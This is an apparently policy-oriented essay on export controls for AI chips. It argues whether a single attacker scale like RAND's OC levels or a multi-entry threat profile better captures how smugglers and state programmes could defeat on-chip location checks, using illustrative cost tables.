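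Like RAND's levels, the profile describes an operation rather than an organisation. If a broker, a laboratory and a data centre work together, their shared profile includes the broker's front companies, the laboratory's specialists and the number of years the data centre needs the chips.

Here is the profile for three invented operations: two smugglers who resemble defendants in known cases, and a state programme, which is a military project that buys its chips from smugglers. The two smugglers earn a markup of $10,000 a chip and will spend up to a tenth of their total markup on developing or buying an attack.

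| Entry | Small reseller | Large smuggling network | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development capacity | No engineers, $400,000 | No engineers, $20 million | 100 chip specialists, $100 million |
| Most it would pay per chip | $10,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 or more |
| Number of chips | 400 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Time needed | Weeks | A year | Five years |
| Logistics and cover | One front company | An insider, warehouses and fake servers | Whatever its suppliers have |
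| State protection | None where it buys | None where it buys, some where it delivers | Complete at home |
| Need for secrecy | Until the buyer pays | Until the last shipment | Low for the chips, high for the method |

On RAND's scale, the reseller would be at OC1 or OC2. The network would be at OC3 because it has an insider. The state programme would be at OC4 judged by its staff and OC5 judged by its money. The three attackers fall in the same order on the profile's entry for development capacity, but not on several others. The network has four times as many chips as the state programme and much better cover. It also has the most to lose from early discovery, since one bad inspection could end a business that still has thousands of chips to deliver. A reseller based in Shenzhen could have as much legal protection as the state programme.

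In the state's case, the entry for secrecy refers to its method. The programme wants to hide the method so that the manufacturer can't fix the flaw, but it doesn't much mind if Washington knows that it has the chips. This secrecy also helps exporters, because it keeps anyone else from using the method.

The next table shows how the three operations would do against four chip designs. An attack on the shared weakness costs $1 million to develop and $200 a chip to use. Key extraction costs $5 million to develop and $7,200 a chip to use, and each chip takes four days of an expert's time.

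| Chip design | Small reseller | Large smuggling network | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| A silent chip only triggers an investigation | Disconnects it | Disconnects it | Disconnects it |
| The chip stops without a valid check, but has a shared weakness | $950 a chip, if someone sells the method for $300,000 | $250 a chip, if it can hire the developers | $400 a chip |
| The chip stops without a valid check, and each key needs separate extraction | Can't afford the development | $7,450 a chip, but needs 320 experts for a year | $8,200 a chip, in about ten months |
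| The attacker must disable thousands of security blocks | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

RAND's ranking of attackers predicts the result only for key extraction, where the state succeeds and the other two almost certainly fail. All three attackers defeat the first design without technical skill, and none can afford to defeat the last. The network pays the least per chip to exploit the shared weakness because it can spread the development cost over the most chips.

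The network would fail at key extraction mainly because it couldn't find 320 suitable experts and its customers wouldn't wait. It could afford the work, since at $7,450 a chip it would still keep $2,550 of its markup on each one. A regulator who looked only at the network's $200 million in total markup would therefore overestimate the danger to a well-designed chip. But if a chip has a shared weakness, the network is more dangerous than its lack of engineers alone would suggest.

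Cooperation between the state programme and the network would change these results. If the state programme finished its own chips and then lent the network its 100 specialists, they could extract about 6,250 keys a year. The network's 20,000 chips would take them more than three years, and by then many would be close to obsolete. If the state instead told the network about a weakness shared by all the chips, the network could use it on every chip within months. Sharing the weakness would be much more dangerous, even though it might require only one document and no specialists.

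The profile also suggests different defences against each operation. Customer vetting and surprise inspections should work best against the network, which needs a plausible customer and has to stay hidden for a year. They would do less against a reseller who can abandon his company after one order. Against the state programme, the exporter mostly has to rely on the cost of attacking each chip and on stopping the network that supplies the programme.

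### One scale or a profile?

The best reason to keep five levels is that people can use them. A chip designer, an export official and a member of Congress can all learn what OC3 means in a few minutes, and a rule can require a chip to resist it. Lawmakers are unlikely to write a table with seven entries into a law. Security teams can also already use RAND's levels for the manufacturer's signing keys, so a second system would make coordination harder.

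A rule could still be short if the regulator did the analysis beforehand and gave exporters only the resulting requirement. It might require, for example, that unlocking 20,000 chips cost at least $10,000 a chip, based on the profile of a large smuggling network. Burga's draft rule already calls for protections whose cost to the attacker rises with the number of chips. Under CNAS's proposal to match security features to export destinations, the regulator could choose a different reference profile for each group of countries.

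Levels probably also have the advantage of being harder to bargain over. With a seven-entry profile, a manufacturer can dispute each entry until the requirement fits a chip it already sells. The regulator could reduce this problem by fixing a few reference profiles and reviewing them on a set schedule, but lobbyists would still have more numbers to argue about than with a single level.

A more technical objection is that the profile requires figures nobody has. The published evidence doesn't show what it would cost to extract a device key from a current AI chip, and diverters' budgets aren't public. A table of guesses can look more reliable than it is, whereas RAND at least discussed its scores with dozens of experts.

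Even with levels, someone still has to guess whether a chip resists an OC3 attacker. Tests could replace some of that guesswork. CNAS recommended a public prize for finding flaws in the hardware security of AI chips. According to Baker and colleagues, companies that pay for such discoveries rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws, and Nvidia said it had no such programme. If a $1 million prize went unclaimed for two years, that would be some evidence that the attack isn't cheap, but not proof, because a working method could be worth far more than the prize to a smuggling network with 20,000 chips.

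The main argument for the profile is that a single level groups together attackers with different abilities. A broker and an intelligence operation with $20 million each would both exceed RAND's OC4 budget ceiling, but only the intelligence operation is likely to know how to examine a chip under a microscope.

The same confusion can affect manufacturers' terms. O'Gara and colleagues define hardware as tamper-proof if tampering is impossible within the capabilities and budget of "any relevant threat actor", and as only tamper-resistant if some relevant attackers can afford to break it. The same chip could therefore be tamper-proof if the relevant attackers are all resellers, but only tamper-resistant if they include a state. If a manufacturer says that a chip resists "OC3", the buyer can't tell whether this includes a network with an OC3 insider and twenty times the OC3 budget. With a profile,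 the manufacturer would have to specify which attackers it had in mind.

A diverter's profile and level can both go out of date quickly, for instance when he buys a method that he could never have developed. His level would then have to jump from OC1 to perhaps OC4, even though he had gained only one ability. In his profile, only the development capacity changes, so the regulator can see that the chip's protections need review while the methods for investigating front companies can stay as they are.

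Seven entries may well be too many. State protection and the need for secrecy overlap, because a diverter whom the police leave alone has less to hide. A bigger operation also usually has both more chips and better logistics. The public record contains only a handful of detailed cases, too few to show that every entry matters. A shorter version might keep development capacity, the limit on per-chip cost, the number of chips and the consequences of discovery.

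A single scale loses more information when these entries don't rise together. Among known chip diverters, money and technical skill haven't risen together, but that could change if chips stopped working without a valid location check. Brokers without engineers would have to hire some, buy a way around the check or leave the business, and the largest remaining operations might then also be the most skilled. A market in cheap, ready-made tools would work against this by letting resellers without engineers stay in business.
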